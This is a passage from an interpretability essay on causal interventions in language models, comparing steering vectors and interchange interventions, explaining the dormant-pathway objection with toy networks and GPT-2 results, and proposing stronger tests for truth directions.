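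Steering can produce activations that would not occur naturally. This is less of a problem for truth if the push moves the average false statement to the average true one, since both averages are close to natural activations. It is more of a problem if the push is half or double that size. A half-size push ends midway between the two averages, and statements the model is unsure about may not lie there.

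### Dormant pathways

Even values taken from real runs can act through an unnatural route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also tracks the input, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

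Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). We want the network to behave as if the input were 5, which would give (5, 0, 5). We perform an interchange intervention along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the unread unit and the dormant one. The average of these two units is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the intervention adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as intended, even though the unit that normally carries the input still holds 1. The information about the new input came from the unread unit and reached the output through the dormant one.

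Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, the model relies partly on a signal about which name came first. The researchers trained a direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward network so that swapping its value between prompts would make the model favour the wrong name. This swap reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping all of that network's hidden units at once increased it by 8%.

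They also removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the feed-forward network's output, and the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A search can easily pick up such parts by accident, because 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same check, and its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (An effect above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.) This result is reassuring for work on truth directions, which researchers usually look for in the residual stream.

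Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see the results as facts about distributed representations. They show that in the three-unit network, even the third unit alone, which is the obvious right answer, fails the check. When they remove the part that cannot affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

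Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. If we scale it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the swap gives 5, but the same test on the misleading direction also gives 5. With or without this rescaling, the check does not distinguish the two in this network, because only one direction there affects the output.

The reply also notes that the swap in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and treats this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that moving the preference halfway is substantial for one component, since several usually contribute. The swap of all the hidden units seems more decisive than either argument. If that feed-forward network normally helped the model identify which name came first, replacing its hidden values with those from the other prompt should have moved the answer in the expected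 direction, but it did not.

Adding a mean difference can wake a dormant unit too, which is a concern because mean differences have been among the best directions for steering truth. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a network that answers "A" if any of three units is active. The third unit is active only when the first two entries of the activation add up to more than the last two. The natural activations are

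class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)

class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

None of them activates the third unit. The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two entries add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5. The network now answers "A", but only through the third unit.

Grant and colleagues also found that mean differences, sparse autoencoders and trained interchange interventions all moved activations outside their natural range in real models. This is harmless if the unusual part lies along directions that later layers ignore. To reduce the risk, they trained interventions to land close to natural activations that have the intended values. In a Llama-based model, this brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less successful. This training lowers the chance of activating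 a dormant pathway but cannot rule it out.

### Stronger tests

Interchange interventions avoid oversized pushes and can also help determine how much of an activation matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) swapped parts of activations between correct and incorrect answers in five models and got the best results with one to five dimensions, which steering along one direction could not have shown. Also swapping the whole component, as in GPT-2, tests whether its natural contribution has the same effect.

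In the most demanding test, researchers predict what the model will do with the changed value at its next step. Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at this bit's token from one value to the other without changing the written text. If the model uses the changed value, it should apply the next move to that value.

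In two versions of the task, the model did so 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits with the same number of dimensions. When the researchers kept the edit but chose a different next move, the model's next state changed to match. A vector that only favoured one answer could not produce this pattern. The result also held in Mistral-7B, but both models had been trained specifically to write down their intermediate states.

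In one version of the task, an ordinary steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, which looks almost as good as the other intervention. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that carried the bit. Someone who looked only at the answers would have thought the two interventions did much the same thing.

A similar test for truth could use compound statements. Suppose a model has read two true statements, A and B, and researchers change the truth signal for A to its value for a false statement. The model should reject "A and B" but still accept "A or B". A vector that just makes the model say "false" would affect both answers. Schouten and colleagues came close to this test when they pushed a premise towards false, but they measured another internal signal rather than the model's answers.

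| Test | What it helps rule out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange at natural size | An effect that needs an oversized push | A dormant pathway |
| Other directions of equal size | A response to any large disturbance | A specific but unnatural effect |
| Swapped output labels | A bias towards one word | A signal for something that correlates with truth |
| Predicted effect on the next step | A push towards a fixed answer | An unusual route into a state the model does use |

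### Why models are easier to study than brains

Hanks and colleagues had to assume how much their current changed LIP firing. In a model, researchers know the exact size and direction of every edit and can record its effect on every later activation. They can run the same prompt with and without the edit, so any difference comes from the edit rather than from fatigue, learning or a random change in attention. An edit also cannot travel backwards to earlier layers, whereas stimulation can send impulses backwards along axons.

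Researchers can also trace an effect forwards. In one version of the task with moves, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of changing the bit. In the other version, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, and blocking four together removed about 69%. Experimenters who stimulate a brain can rarely block the individual routes an effect might take.

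MT is easier to work with in one respect, because neurons with the same preference lie together in columns. Researchers have to estimate a truth direction from examples, since it has no such physical location. If the estimate is wrong, even a perfectly precise edit along that direction changes the wrong thing.

Researchers with complete recordings of a network's activations still can't determine what counts as a natural activation, because each activation has thousands of entries and even a large sample of text covers few of their possible combinations. Grant and colleagues show that an edit can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Since researchers can't test every context, they can miss such changes. Self-repair and duplicate signals can also hide a model's dependence on a signal, even in a precisely controlled experiment.
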